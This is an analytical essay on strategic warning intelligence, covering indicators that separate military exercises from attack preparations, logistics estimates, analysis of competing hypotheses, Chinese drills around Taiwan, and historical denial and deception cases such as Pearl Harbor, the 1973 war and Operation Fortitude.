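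A government can keep families away for some months, though the children need schools and the soldiers want them back. It can also easily reverse the decision. Riots, terrorism, an epidemic or fear of attack might explain the departures. A government making a threat could also withdraw diplomats because this is easy to do and the other side will notice. A quiet evacuation of families from the suspected attacker's own garrisons is harder to explain as a bluff, but a state that fears attack is almost as likely to order one as a state planning to attack.

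### Leave, conscripts and routine training

A commander going to war wants full units, so he cancels leave, and his government may keep conscripts past their discharge date. For an exercise he needs only the units taking part, and he usually knows the dates early enough to schedule leave around them. A ban on leave in units with no announced role, or a delay in discharging conscripts after the exercise ends, is therefore stronger evidence of preparations for attack.

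Soldiers tell their families when they can't come home, and employers notice when a man doesn't return to work. Even so, a secretive state can hide a lot. Grabo wrote that American intelligence was often more likely to detect and promptly report the movement of one submarine than the call-up of half a million troops. Much of the evidence for North Vietnam's mobilization in 1964 and 1965 came from Hanoi's public appeals for recruits.

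Indicator lists often include both an unusually high level of training and an almost complete halt to it. Grabo explained that these belong to different periods. Intensive practice for a particular kind of operation may come weeks, months or even years before an attack, and may show only that an army wants to be ready. The North Vietnamese army, for example, rehearsed attacks in detail on sand tables, which are scale models of the ground. In the last few weeks before an attack, an abrupt halt to routine training is usually the more specific sign.

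When commanders think fighting may be close, they call troops back from training areas to prepare them. They do not send missile crews to distant ranges or anti-aircraft units to firing areas, because they need them at their posts. Air and naval patrols may increase at the same time. Grabo warned that an observer who reports that "things look pretty quiet" may therefore be describing an army on alert. The observer needs a baseline of normal activity to tell the difference.

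These measures are a small burden on the first day, but the burden grows as they continue. Soldiers who miss leave grow resentful, farms and factories go without the conscripts kept in service, and units that stop training lose skill. A government can end all these measures with a single order.

Bad weather, a fuel shortage or a public holiday can halt training, and unrest at home can lead a government to cancel leave. A real alert is also ambiguous. US forces have five levels of readiness, called DEFCONs, from 5 in normal times to 1 for the most serious emergency, and each requires particular preparations. According to Grabo, a state goes to full readiness only when it expects hostilities, but it may expect them because it is planning to attack or because it thinks someone else is.

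### Logistics depth and a division's daily tonnage

Logistics depth is how many days of fighting the fuel, ammunition, repair and medical stocks near the front would support. The U.S. Army manual has a simple formula for the weight of such a stock:

number of soldiers × pounds per soldier per day × days of supply ÷ 2,000 = short tons

A short ton is 2,000 pounds, or about 0.907 tonnes. The table applies the manual's rates for a temperate climate to its armoured division of 18,057 soldiers.

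| Supply | Pounds per soldier per day | Tonnes per day for the division |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and other petroleum products | 54.29 | 445 |
| Ammunition | 31.29 | 256 |
| Replacement vehicles, weapons and other major equipment | 15.00 | 123 |
| Construction and barrier materials | 8.50 | 70 |
| Food | 4.03 | 33 |
| Clothing, tents and tools | 3.67 | 30 |
| Personal items for sale to soldiers | 3.20 | 26 |
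| Repair parts | 2.50 | 20 |
| Medical supplies | 1.22 | 10 |
| Total | 123.70 | 1,013 |

So the division needs roughly 1,000 tonnes a day, or about 30,000 tonnes for a month, excluding water. Fuel and ammunition make up nearly 70 per cent of that weight. The manual allows 4.3 to 7.3 gallons of water per soldier per day for a division in a temperate climate, which would add about 300 to 500 tonnes a day if the army had to bring it all in.

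This is a rough estimate. The rates are averages for a whole theatre of war, including troops far behind the front, and the ammunition figure assumes only moderate combat. A division in heavy fighting could need much more. The rates are also old, and Kromm noted in *Determining the Petroleum Supply and Distribution Capabilities of the United States Army* that fuel consumption in brigades and divisions had been rising. Rates also differ between armies. The U.S. War Department estimated in 1945 that a German soldier on the offensive accounted for 25 to 50 pounds of supplies a day, less than half the American figure of 1987.

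A hard exercise can use a large part of the supplies that a war would. Ammunition, replacement equipment and construction materials, which an exercise can largely do without, make up about 44 per cent of the wartime total. Most of the rest is fuel, which tanks also burn in training. The Center for Army Lessons Learned (1987) estimated that an M1 tank at the US Army's desert training centre in California used 210 gallons a day, for 30 kilometres of driving and six hours of idling, though it cautioned that its sample was too small for statistical use. Heavy daily fuel traffic is therefore weak evidence of war.

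The number of days in stock is more useful. At the table's rates, a division with supplies for three days of fighting has about 3,000 tonnes near the front, and one with supplies for 30 days has about 30,000. An exercise ends on a known date, so its planner doesn't need the extra 27,000 tonnes. The hypothetical theatre in the U.S. Army manual has 45 days of ammunition, ten of them in the combat zone. For this division that would mean about 2,600 tonnes of ammunition forward and another 9,000 or so further back, so an observer who looked only at the front would miss most of it.

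Moving stocks on that scale takes many trucks. For a haul of 90 miles, the manual assumes that a truck makes one round trip in a ten-hour shift and that a quarter of the trucks are unavailable at any time. If each truck carries ten tonnes and works two shifts a day, 68 trucks can deliver one division's daily supplies. To build up a month's stock in 15 days, the army would need about 135 trucks per division, and more if the division used supplies in the meantime.

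Few armies have that many trucks to spare for a large force. Grabo thought that no country could substantially increase military transport without affecting civilians, and that this was among the effects outsiders were most likely to detect. She listed shortages of rail wagons, fuel and meat among the signs. When China moved troops to Manchuria in 1950, several reports described extensive disruption of ordinary freight.

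The order in which troops and supplies arrive can give some idea of when an attack will come. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about six months. According to Grabo, they had estimated that military traffic would have to take over the Trans-Siberian Railway for at least 100 days before the Soviet Union could attack them in Manchuria. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and rear-service troops. The Japanese concluded, correctly, that the combat units were all in place and that an attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came on 8 August, without further warning. The Japanese could work out from the supply traffic roughly when the Soviet army would be ready, but not which day it would attack.

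Grabo warned that observers tend to relax when combat units have arrived and nothing happens, although the army may only be waiting for its supplies. She also objected to analysts who suspected a bluff when more supplies arrived than an attack seemed to need, because, she wrote, commanders almost never think they have enough.

Thin stocks do not rule out an attack. Many units of the US 3rd Infantry Division ran dangerously low on ammunition, fuel and water during the 2003 advance on Baghdad, and the division had a major shortage of construction and barrier materials, according to its after-action report, reposted by the military news website StrategyPage. Poor supply planning does not prove that a force is only holding a drill either, though drills do expose it. The US Army's *Beyond Just-In-Time* describes a staff exercise in which the supply officers of an American armoured division never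 planned more than 48 to 72 hours ahead.

Deep stocks can also have innocent explanations. A state may be building a permanent base or preparing for a siege. A state that intends to keep up military pressure for months needs food and fuel for its troops, but much less ammunition as long as nobody is shooting. The mix of supplies is therefore as important as the total. Medical supplies are only about 1 per cent of the weight in the table, so an analyst who looked only at tonnage might ignore them. Grabo worried about this because small items of supply news tend to get lost among reports of tanks and aircraft.

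### Grabo's high-specificity signs

Some preparations weigh almost nothing. Grabo picked out a group of military signs that she thought could only mean an offensive. They may sometimes be more convincing than a stolen attack order or plan, she noted, because analysts often suspect such a document of being a plant, and with good reason. Her list was:

- a change from peacetime to wartime organization, such as turning administrative commands into operational ones
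- the widespread activation of wartime headquarters or alternate command posts
- the release to commanders of tightly controlled weapons, particularly chemical or nuclear ones
- mines in the sea approaches to a coast
- interpreters or prisoner-interrogation teams in front-line units
- active deception, as distinct from tighter secrecy
- extraordinary security measures, such as evacuating military families or clearing people from the border
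- a great increase in reconnaissance, particularly of likely first targets
- sudden and extraordinary camouflage or concealment.

Sending interrogators to the front is a small step that can matter, because an invading army expects prisoners and has to question them quickly, while a drill can make do with a few soldiers playing the part. Posting the teams is easy, though, and an army could keep them there for months. Outsiders will rarely see them and are more likely to learn of them from an intercepted order or a talkative soldier. Exercises with foreign partners also use interpreters, so an analyst should check which language the interpreters speak. If it is the language of a neighbour that is not taking part, an exercise is a much weaker explanation.

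A navy can practise minelaying with dummies instead of real mines. Real mines in a shipping lane endanger all ships, including the navy's own, so somebody is likely to notice them or receive a warning. The mines can stay in place for a long time. The usual innocent explanation is that a state fears a landing and is mining its own coast in defence.

The use of wartime headquarters is a more ambiguous indicator, since staffs often practise in them. An exercise may activate one or several for a week or two, whereas a war needs the whole network for as long as the fighting lasts and produces a great deal of radio traffic. Grabo expected senior commanders to be far busier before a real operation than before even a major exercise, because they would have to revise their plans for the crisis and check every part of them. Knowing where the generals are and how late their staffs are working may therefore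 help an analyst distinguish an exercise from preparations for attack, but generals would also be busy in a state that feared being attacked.

Grabo wrote that defence would never require the actions on this list, which seems too strong. A government that expected an invasion might well clear its border villages, camouflage its aircraft and move to alternate command posts. Her separate advice on defensive measures is more careful, because she would judge them by what was happening to the forces that could attack. For instance, shortly before China entered the Korean War, it suddenly stepped up civil defence after showing little interest in it all summer. A large army was gathering in Manchuria at the same time, so the most likely explanation was that China expected retaliation for something it was about to do.

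### Comparing the indicators

The table rates each indicator on cost, perishability, reversibility and visibility. Cost includes the burden on civilians. Perishability also covers measures that a government must soon renew or abandon, such as a ban on leave. Visibility means how easily a foreign observer could notice the indicator.

The four ratings marked with a dagger rest on evidence. Storage limits support the rating for how perishable blood is, and the tonnage estimate supports the rating for how costly a month's supplies are. Grabo's experience supports the ratings for how visible supplies and retained conscripts are. The other ratings are judgments and could change with the country or the season. No single indicator is at once costly, perishable, hard to reverse and easy to see, so an analyst needs several.

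| Indicator | Cost | Perishability | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live ammunition issued and stocked forward | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Refrigerated blood at the front | Moderate | High† | Moderate; unused blood goes to waste | Moderate |
| Field hospitals | Moderate | Low | High | High |
| Doctors called up | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Bridging and road-repair stores | Moderate | Low | High | High |
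| Military families evacuated | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| Diplomats withdrawn | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Leave cancelled and routine training halted | Low at first, then rising | High | High | Moderate, and low without a baseline |
| Conscripts retained | Moderate, and rising | Moderate | High | Low in a secretive state† |
| A month's supplies near the front | Very high† | Low, apart from medical stocks | Low; slow to remove | High† |
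| Interrogators and interpreters in front-line units | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Mines in sea approaches | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Wartime headquarters activated | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate; the secrets may be lost | Moderate |

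## Setting a baseline and running the watch

No single indicator is conclusive, so an analyst has to follow many at once, often for months. Most of the routine below comes from Grabo, who drew on her years with the Watch Committee. It begins with listing the indicators and ends with stating a judgment, and each step tends to have its own kind of error.

### The list and the record of past exercises

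The analyst first writes the list of indicators. Grabo drew on three kinds of knowledge: what almost any state does before a war, the doctrine of the particular state, and what that state did in its most recent war or crisis. Doctrine helps because staff officers usually do what their schools taught them. A unit whose mobilization plan includes taking trucks from a local business will very probably take them before it goes to fight. Past operations show what an army does in practice, but this evidence goes out of date. Grabo called the study of China's 1950 intervention in Korea invaluable but would not treat it as an absolute guide to what China would do next time.

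American agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948, starting with one for the whole communist bloc. In the 1950s they added special lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait. They also sorted the indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, hoping to judge how close a war was. Most lists later dropped these categories, because a step that came months early in one crisis could come at the last minute in another. In 1956, for example, the Soviet army made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt within a few days.

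The most common mistake with indicator lists is to count the ticked items and treat the total as a score. Grabo warned that even a war with a great national mobilization may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a thorough list, and that even the best intelligence collection will detect only some of those. A low total may therefore mean very little. She thought the lists most helped the people who wrote them, because writing them meant working out in detail how the other state would go to war.

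The analyst then builds a baseline from past exercises. For each one, she records the dates, the place, the units and the notice given, then marks each preparation on the list as done, not done or impossible to check. She needs to record the preparations that were not done to estimate how often exercises include a given step.

A short record supports only a rough estimate. Suppose an army has held ten comparable exercises and brought real blood to none of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. The probability that the next exercise will include blood is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. The analyst would need 23 exercises without blood to reach the 4 per cent in the earlier worked example.

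Agencies often fail here by throwing the record away. Grabo recalled that for ten years hardly anybody asked for the studies of Soviet behaviour in the Hungarian crisis, and that interest revived in the summer of 1968. Agencies also fail by assuming they know what normal activity looks like. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an office with no current information could report "normal" every day and nearly always be right. Its readers would wrongly suppose that it would notice a change.

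### Collection and the chronology

Someone then has to look for each item on the list. Grabo found that field collectors might have the indicator list in the safe but almost never received a question about any item on it. When a crisis began, they needed to know exactly what to look for and where, and to be excused from routine requests. She wanted people who knew particular cities well to write a short list for each. Such a list might name the rail yard, the barracks and the hospital to visit.

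Indicators still do not always guide intelligence collection. NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, described this problem at the combatant commands, the senior headquarters that direct American operations. Staffs there had moved away from basing their priority intelligence requirements (the questions they most need answered) on the decisions a commander has to make. As a result, the indicators in the warning system no longer matched those in the requirements.

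The analyst enters each report in a chronology under the date when the event happened, not the date when the report arrived. In an invented example, a teacher mentions on 4 March that officers' families left a garrison town on 2 March. On 12 March a conscript's letter reveals that his unit postponed discharges on 1 March. On 25 March somebody finds new ammunition stacks in a satellite photograph taken on 3 March. Sorted by arrival, these would look like three oddities spread over three weeks, but the chronology places them within three days, which gives the analyst reason to ask what the leadership decided at the end of February.

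Grabo thought no other method was as useful as a chronology. She wanted it to include rumours and unconfirmed reports, marked as such, and the defender's own actions, since these may explain what the other side did. Critics objected that a chronology makes events look connected just because they happened together. She agreed that this was a fair criticism of analysts who included everything, but replied that after a crisis people nearly always judged more of the information to be relevant than they had at the time. Her reply is weaker than it looks, because people who know that a war came will find connections more easily.

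Few analysts keep a chronology, because it takes so much time. Those who do may wait too long for confirmation. In the summer of 1950, reports accumulated that Chinese troops were moving north, and by late July it was clear that large parts of China's Fourth Field Army had left the south. The specialists who kept the official record of enemy units would not list any unit in Manchuria until they could identify it. They did not let the watch reports mention that any part of that army was there until the end of August, and they did not raise their estimate of Chinese strength in the region until about October. Grabo reckoned that their rules delayed the warning by at least six weeks.

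Supply reports are easily lost among news of tanks and aircraft. Putting supply and medical items under their own heading, with one person responsible for it, takes little effort and guards against this.

### "Not seen" and "looked for and absent"

Each item on the list needs one of three entries: "seen", "looked for and absent", or "not covered". An "absent" entry also needs a date, since a depot that was empty on 3 March may be full by the 20th.

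The usual mistake is to treat an indicator that nobody checked as absent. Grabo complained of field reports that said only "mobilization, negative". Headquarters needed to know which parts of the country the observers had covered, and whether anyone had visited the reserve depots or the places where recruits reported for duty. She also suggested giving readers a list of things that could be happening without the agencies being able to detect them.

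A watch can miss even large military movements. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with the equipment for whole missile regiments, and no rumour of their departure reached the West. American intelligence noticed something unusual only because the force had to travel by sea. Western agencies were also almost completely surprised when East Germany closed the border through Berlin in August 1961, although they thought they had better sources in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world.

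### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The analyst now weighs each item against all three explanations: attack, coercion and exercise. Grabo thought a simple method was enough, in which people go through the evidence together and mark each piece yes, no or maybe for war, for peace and for the stages between. But she found that agencies tended to settle their positions beforehand and then discuss those positions at the meeting instead of the evidence.

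Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a more formal version of this step. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She sets aside items that fit every hypothesis equally well. She then ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against them and treats the one with the least as the most likely. Finally, she checks how far the result depends on a few items and lists future events that would change it. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the procedure "surprisingly effective" and "proven".

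In the earlier example of troops and blood, ACH sets aside the massed troops because they fit all three explanations. The blood counts against an exercise, but an analyst would probably mark it as consistent with both attack and coercion, leaving those two tied. Bayes' rule, by contrast, made coercion nearly twice as likely as attack. The results differ because ACH ignores base rates and does not distinguish evidence that fits a hypothesis well from evidence that fits it tolerably.

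The early evidence for structured methods was encouraging. In 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an experiment he had run at American military intelligence centres. According to Grabo's book, analysts reviewed two well-documented international situations that had called for warning decisions, and those familiar with structured comparison of hypotheses had an advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported his conclusion that analysis has a neglected scientific side and would benefit from more structure.

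*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviewed later tests of ACH itself, which were mostly small. Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those with no experience of analysis but not in the experienced ones, partly because the experienced people had shown less bias to begin with. Convertino and colleagues studied nine groups of three students, but every group used a version of ACH, so there was nothing to compare it with. Kretz and colleagues studied 27 junior engineers, and those using ACH did not consistently do better than those using two other techniques.

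Dhami and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half received half a day of training in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. All judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and had 12 items of evidence, with the frequency of each trait in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man most probably belonged to the tribe with 30 per cent of the population, and the probability that he did was 46 per cent.

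| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the result depended on particular items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate, and far fewer of them used the base rates. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the same analysts' probability estimates in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. The ACH group's estimates were less consistent with the rules of probability and marginally less accurate. Maegherman and colleagues also found no benefit from ACH when they gave 191 law students a criminal case in 2020. Students trained in ACH and students who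 had only read about bias both looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone. That is a weak defence of the method, because analysts fresh from a course probably follow it about as closely as working analysts ever will. A better defence is that the task was unlike warning. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, noted that earlier tests had used numerical evidence assumed to be perfectly accurate. The British trial also gave the analysts their four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed, which in warning is often coercion.

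On this evidence, the table is worth keeping as a record of what the analysts considered, but they should not reach an answer by counting the inconsistent items. They can put base rates in the top row and rough probabilities in the cells to turn it into the Bayesian table used earlier.

### The judgment, and readiness mistaken for a date

A finished judgment gives a probability for each explanation and names the events that would change it. Grabo offered five questions as a check on whether an attack makes sense for the other side:

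1. Is its leadership committed to the objective?
2. Could force achieve the objective, at least in part?
3. Does it have enough force, or will it soon?
4. Have the other options run out?
5. Is the risk tolerable?

Five firm yes answers suggest that an attack is likely, and each no makes it less likely. The questions can fail when the defender answers them from his own point of view. Before October 1973, Israel assumed that Egypt would not attack because it could not win. But President Anwar Sadat had correctly estimated that even a military failure would get him the political result he wanted.

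Analysts often use a stock phrase to avoid making a judgment. Grabo disliked reports that new deployments increased an enemy's capability to attack "if he should decide to do so". The phrase implies that the enemy has decided nothing yet, although large deployments follow from decisions of some kind. It also lets readers assume that intelligence analysts will learn of the final decision in time.

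The most damaging mistake at this stage is to treat the day an army is ready as the day it will attack. Grabo's article on timing, *Strategic Warning*, cited a study of 162 operations for which the attacker had set a date. About 51 per cent began on schedule, 44 per cent were late and 5 per cent were early. Even an analyst who knew the planned date would therefore have had the right day only about half the time. Weather and unfinished preparations were the most common reasons for delay. The Germans postponed their 1916 offensive at Verdun nine times because of the weather.

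The evidence does not reliably improve as the day of an attack approaches. Outsiders can best see the movements of large units and their supplies, which may be over weeks beforehand. The army must still hold staff conferences, issue ammunition and give the order, but it can do all of this with little visible activity, so the last days may even look like a lull.

Readers lose confidence in a forecast that names a date, or seems to, if the date passes without an attack. In the first week of October 1969, the US watch report predicted a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. It repeated the forecast for eight weeks, until the committee dropped it because readers had begun to question it, although nobody thought it was wrong. The committee renewed the warning in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. Analysts can also mistake an adversary's delay for a decision not to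 act. In October 1950, as North Korean resistance collapsed, the American warning committee reported that China had probably become less likely to intervene openly. Within a week, UN forces met Chinese troops in Korea.

Grabo therefore ranked the judgments by how far a government should trust them. It should place the most trust in the judgment of whether a state is preparing to attack, which analysts have a good chance of getting right. Next come whether the preparations are complete, when they will be complete, and finally the date of the attack. She would keep the warning in force as long as the forces stay in place and their supplies keep arriving.

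Exercises make an army's readiness harder to judge. One already under way is mildly reassuring because the army has burned fuel, spread its units over a training area and committed its staff to a script, and would have to collect and resupply its units before it could attack. The buildup beforehand is more worrying because units arrive fully fueled and the announced exercise explains their presence, so an attacker can move his force into position and never start the drill. Grabo worried less about this when the training area was well behind the border, as it often was. But analysts who don't expect a war will accept the explanation wherever the units gather. In June 1950, those who noticed North Korea's final preparations took them for exercises.

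### Chinese drills around Taiwan

The Chinese government claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since 2022 its Eastern Theater Command, the headquarters responsible for the area, has run large drills around the island, usually after a political event that angered Beijing.

| Exercise | Dates | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| No code name | From 4 August 2022 | Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives |
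| Joint Sword | 8–10 April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with Pelosi's successor in California |
| Joint Sword-2024A | 23–24 May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te |
| Joint Sword-2024B | 14 October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | 1–2 April 2025 | Lai's description of China as a hostile foreign force |
| Justice Mission-2025 | 29–30 December 2025 | A large US arms package for Taiwan |

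The list of indicators for a landing has to rest mainly on doctrine, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Chinese military writing describes a campaign of blockade and missile strikes followed by a landing. Drills around Taiwan have rehearsed much of the blockade and strike phase. Warships and aircraft surrounded the island, coast guard vessels joined from 2024, and live fire included ballistic missiles in 2022 and rockets in December 2025. The baseline also has to include drills that China never names. In December 2024 Taiwan reported about 90 Chinese navy and coast guard ships at sea across a wide area, but China announced no exercise.

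Most of these drills were short, and advance notice shrank from about two days in 2022 to almost none in 2024. The 2022 drill ran past its announced end without an attack, so an overrun of a few days is weaker evidence of an attack than it would otherwise be. Six drills are too few to give a useful base rate for attack.

American and Taiwanese officials worry that a Chinese drill could hide preparations for an attack. In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, called China's manoeuvres around Taiwan rehearsals and said that the label of an exercise might soon hide the warning signs of an operation. Taiwan's defence ministry has planned for China turning a drill into an attack. An exercise under way is much less reassuring here than it is on land. A frigate on exercise east of Taiwan is already where it would be at the start of a blockade, and missile crews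 on the mainland can fire from where they train.

A landing would need much more, because China would have to carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and keep it supplied under fire. Outsiders could expect to see ferries and cargo ships leave their commercial routes and gather at ports near the troops, along with minesweepers, transport aircraft and stocks of ammunition, fuel and blood. The army would probably keep its trained conscripts past their usual discharge. China discharges conscripts twice a year, around March and September, so analysts know when to check.

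Some of these items need their own baseline. Chinese troops practise landings every summer, sometimes with civilian ferries, so ferries loading armour in July are much weaker evidence than ferries loading it in February. In March 2025 China tried out barges with long extending bridges on a southern beach, and a second sighting will mean less than the first. Collection is fairly good for shipping, since merchant ships broadcast their positions, though crews can switch the transmitters off. It is much poorer for blood stocks in military hospitals, where the accurate entry is usually "not covered".

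Sceptics doubt that a drill could conceal an invasion. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2022, John Culver, a retired CIA specialist on the Chinese military, said he expected months of visible preparation before an invasion, including a surge in missile production, a halt to discharges from the army and measures to protect the economy from sanctions. If he is right, a two-day drill without any of these signs is practice or pressure, however many ships take part.

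Culver's argument is convincing for a full landing, but much less so for a blockade, a missile bombardment or the seizure of a small outlying island, which need fewer troops and little beyond what the drills have already brought out. The officials' warnings are strongest for these smaller attacks. Analysts therefore need at least two attack hypotheses, because the absence of ferries and blood supplies is strong evidence against a landing but hardly any against a blockade.

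The answers to Grabo's five questions are mixed. Beijing is plainly committed to the objective, and force might achieve it. Whether China could land and supply enough troops is in dispute. It can still apply political and economic pressure, and a war that might involve the United States would be very risky. By her rule, a deliberate invasion is unlikely while those answers hold, though leaders who overrated their own army could answer differently.

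An analyst assessing the next drill of this type might assign most of the probability to combined practice and pressure, a small part to a blockade or strikes with little further warning, and very little to a landing. The probability of a landing should rise sharply if ferries are missing from their routes for weeks outside the summer season, conscripts are kept past September, or there are repeated blood drives in the coastal provinces. Better signs of a blockade would be orders for merchant ships to submit to inspection, or a closure of sea and air routes with no end date.

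## How attackers hide, disguise or fake the indicators

A staff planning an attack can draw up much the same list of indicators as the analysts watching it, and then make the items on the list look normal. Intelligence services call this denial (hiding real preparations) and deception (planting false evidence). Attackers have four main methods. They suppress an indicator by skipping the preparation or keeping it out of sight, disguise it with a harmless explanation, compress the most telling steps into the last hours, or fabricate preparations for something they don't intend to do. Each method has drawbacks, and an attacker may leave an indicator in view because the drawbacks of hiding it are too great.

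### Suppression: Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973

On 5, 6 and 7 December 1941, just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its navy sent sailors from the Yokosuka barracks on a sightseeing tour of Tokyo. CAF Utah Wing's *Mitsuo Fuchida's Story*, an account by the officer who led the air attack, describes the tour as one of several measures to hide the fleet's movements. Japan could easily spare those sailors because the carriers were already at sea and did not need them.

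Japan also told few people about the plan. Fuchida learned in September that he might lead the attack. Most of the force learned the target only when the ships assembled in a remote bay on 22 November, as Hanyok (2008) recounts in *Catching the Fox Unaware*. The navy's written war plan of 5 November accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia. According to Grabo, it left out Pearl Harbor, and commanders passed on that part of the order by word of mouth. A spy who stole this genuine plan would not have learned from it about the attack on Pearl Harbor.

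Japan kept its carriers under radio silence while sending out misleading signals. Its planners knew the risk because one of their carriers had broken silence near Formosa in July 1941, and a Japanese radio team had then intercepted the British message reporting its position. Japan also censored its newspapers and kept foreign attachés away from its naval yards, so American estimates of the fleet's location depended almost entirely on radio. American bearings repeatedly placed the carriers in or near home waters, where US analysts expected them to wait in any war. Hanyok calls the reliance on a single source the decisive weakness.

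*A New View of Pearl Harbor* disagrees, and blames a shortage of American codebreakers rather than Japanese silence or deception. Hanyok's own evidence offers some support for this. In 1941 the US Navy had recovered only about a tenth of the code groups in Japan's main naval code, mostly digits and stock phrases. When codebreakers finally read the intercepted messages in 1945 and 1946, they found substantial detail about the planning. Radio silence hid the carriers' location but not the orders Japan had already sent in a code the Americans might have broken.

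Egypt suppressed indicators on a larger scale before it and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Tal Tovy describes the plan in *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army collection on military deception. Egyptian units drew up lists of soldiers who wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca, and sent messages about them on open channels for Israel to intercept. Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers by the Suez Canal without helmets or weapons, swimming and fishing. Division commanders learned the date of the attack on 3 October, and brigade and battalion commanders on 5 October. Several Egyptian ministers, including the foreign minister, were abroad when the war began.

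Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October. Those released did not belong to front-line units, so the army could spare them. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) adds that the Egyptian staff knew Israel was watching the pilgrims.

Some of the concealment weakened Egypt's forces. A record in the Israel State Archives describes a warning that an Israeli source gave shortly before the attack. The source said that 12 Egyptian fighter pilots were training on the MiG-23 in the Soviet Union, and that the head of the air force had asked for them back. President Sadat refused, and also left officers studying abroad where they were. The source gave no reason, but a sudden recall would have been an obvious sign of war.

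### Disguise: Egypt's autumn exercise

An attacker who can't hide military activity can give a false public explanation for it, called a cover story. The most common cover story is that the activity is an exercise, and the Soviet-led force that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 used this one.

Egypt had held large exercises every spring and autumn since 1968, and the one planned for 1 to 7 October 1973 looked like the others. Israel knew that in the exercise scenario Egypt would cross the Suez Canal and conquer all of Sinai within seven days. The Egyptian army plainly could not do that, so the scenario seemed to confirm that this was only a drill. The real plan was to take a strip of Sinai about 8 to 12 kilometres wide.

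The bridging equipment was the hardest to explain, because each convoy needed hundreds of vehicles. Egypt moved most of the equipment to the canal several weeks before the exercise, hid some of it there and sent the convoys back west. It repeated this in different areas. An observer who counted vehicles would have seen them arrive and leave, as they do in any exercise. To detect the trick, he would have needed to know what the trucks carried in each direction.

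This kind of disguise exploits the baseline. Each autumn exercise that ended without an attack made the next one look safer, and a state that plans far enough ahead can create such a record on purpose. A false alarm also helps the attacker. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports of an Egyptian buildup and began mobilizing reserves, though its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, insisted that war was very unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Tovy could not establish whether Egypt had really meant to attack that spring.

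### Compression: Syria's short last step

In 1973, Israel planned on having 24 to 48 hours' notice of an attack, in which it would mobilize the reservists who made up most of its army. Israeli intelligence concluded early on 6 October that an attack was coming that day, which left about ten hours. An attacker facing such a defender has to hide the most telling steps only until fewer than 24 hours remain, and can then take them openly.

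In 1973, Syria could delay visible preparations more easily than Egypt. Its regular troops were on alert all year, between a few hundred metres and several kilometres from the Israelis, and could switch from defence to attack with hardly any visible preparation. Syrian commanders learned that they were going to war only on the morning of the attack. Egypt had to cross the Suez Canal and needed weeks of preparation, but it too put off what it could, evacuating civilians from the canal zone only after the fighting had started. This left them exposed to Israeli fire.

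Officers who hear of an attack a day ahead have little time to plan or to correct mistakes. Egypt could accept this because its army had practised the crossing for years. Stockpiling heavy supplies in a few days is much harder. By the earlier planning figures, an army needs about 135 trucks per division to build up a month's supplies in 15 days, but about 675 to do it in three, and taking that many from civilian work would itself attract attention.

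### Fabrication: Operation Fortitude and the costly bluff

In 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would invade France but not where or when. Operation Fortitude aimed to make them expect the main landing at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, instead of in Normandy. The plan centred on a fictitious army group in south-east England under a real and famous general, George Patton. Scott Farquhar writes in Rein's collection that a force of about 1,200 men ran much of the deception. They built dummy camps and sent radio traffic for headquarters that did not exist, partly by transmitting edited messages from real units elsewhere.

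The Germans learned about the forces in England mainly from their spies and from intercepted radio traffic. British intelligence controlled all the spies, and the Allies managed the radio traffic. German aircraft rarely got through to take photographs. By breaking German codes, the Allies could also see how far the Germans believed the deception.

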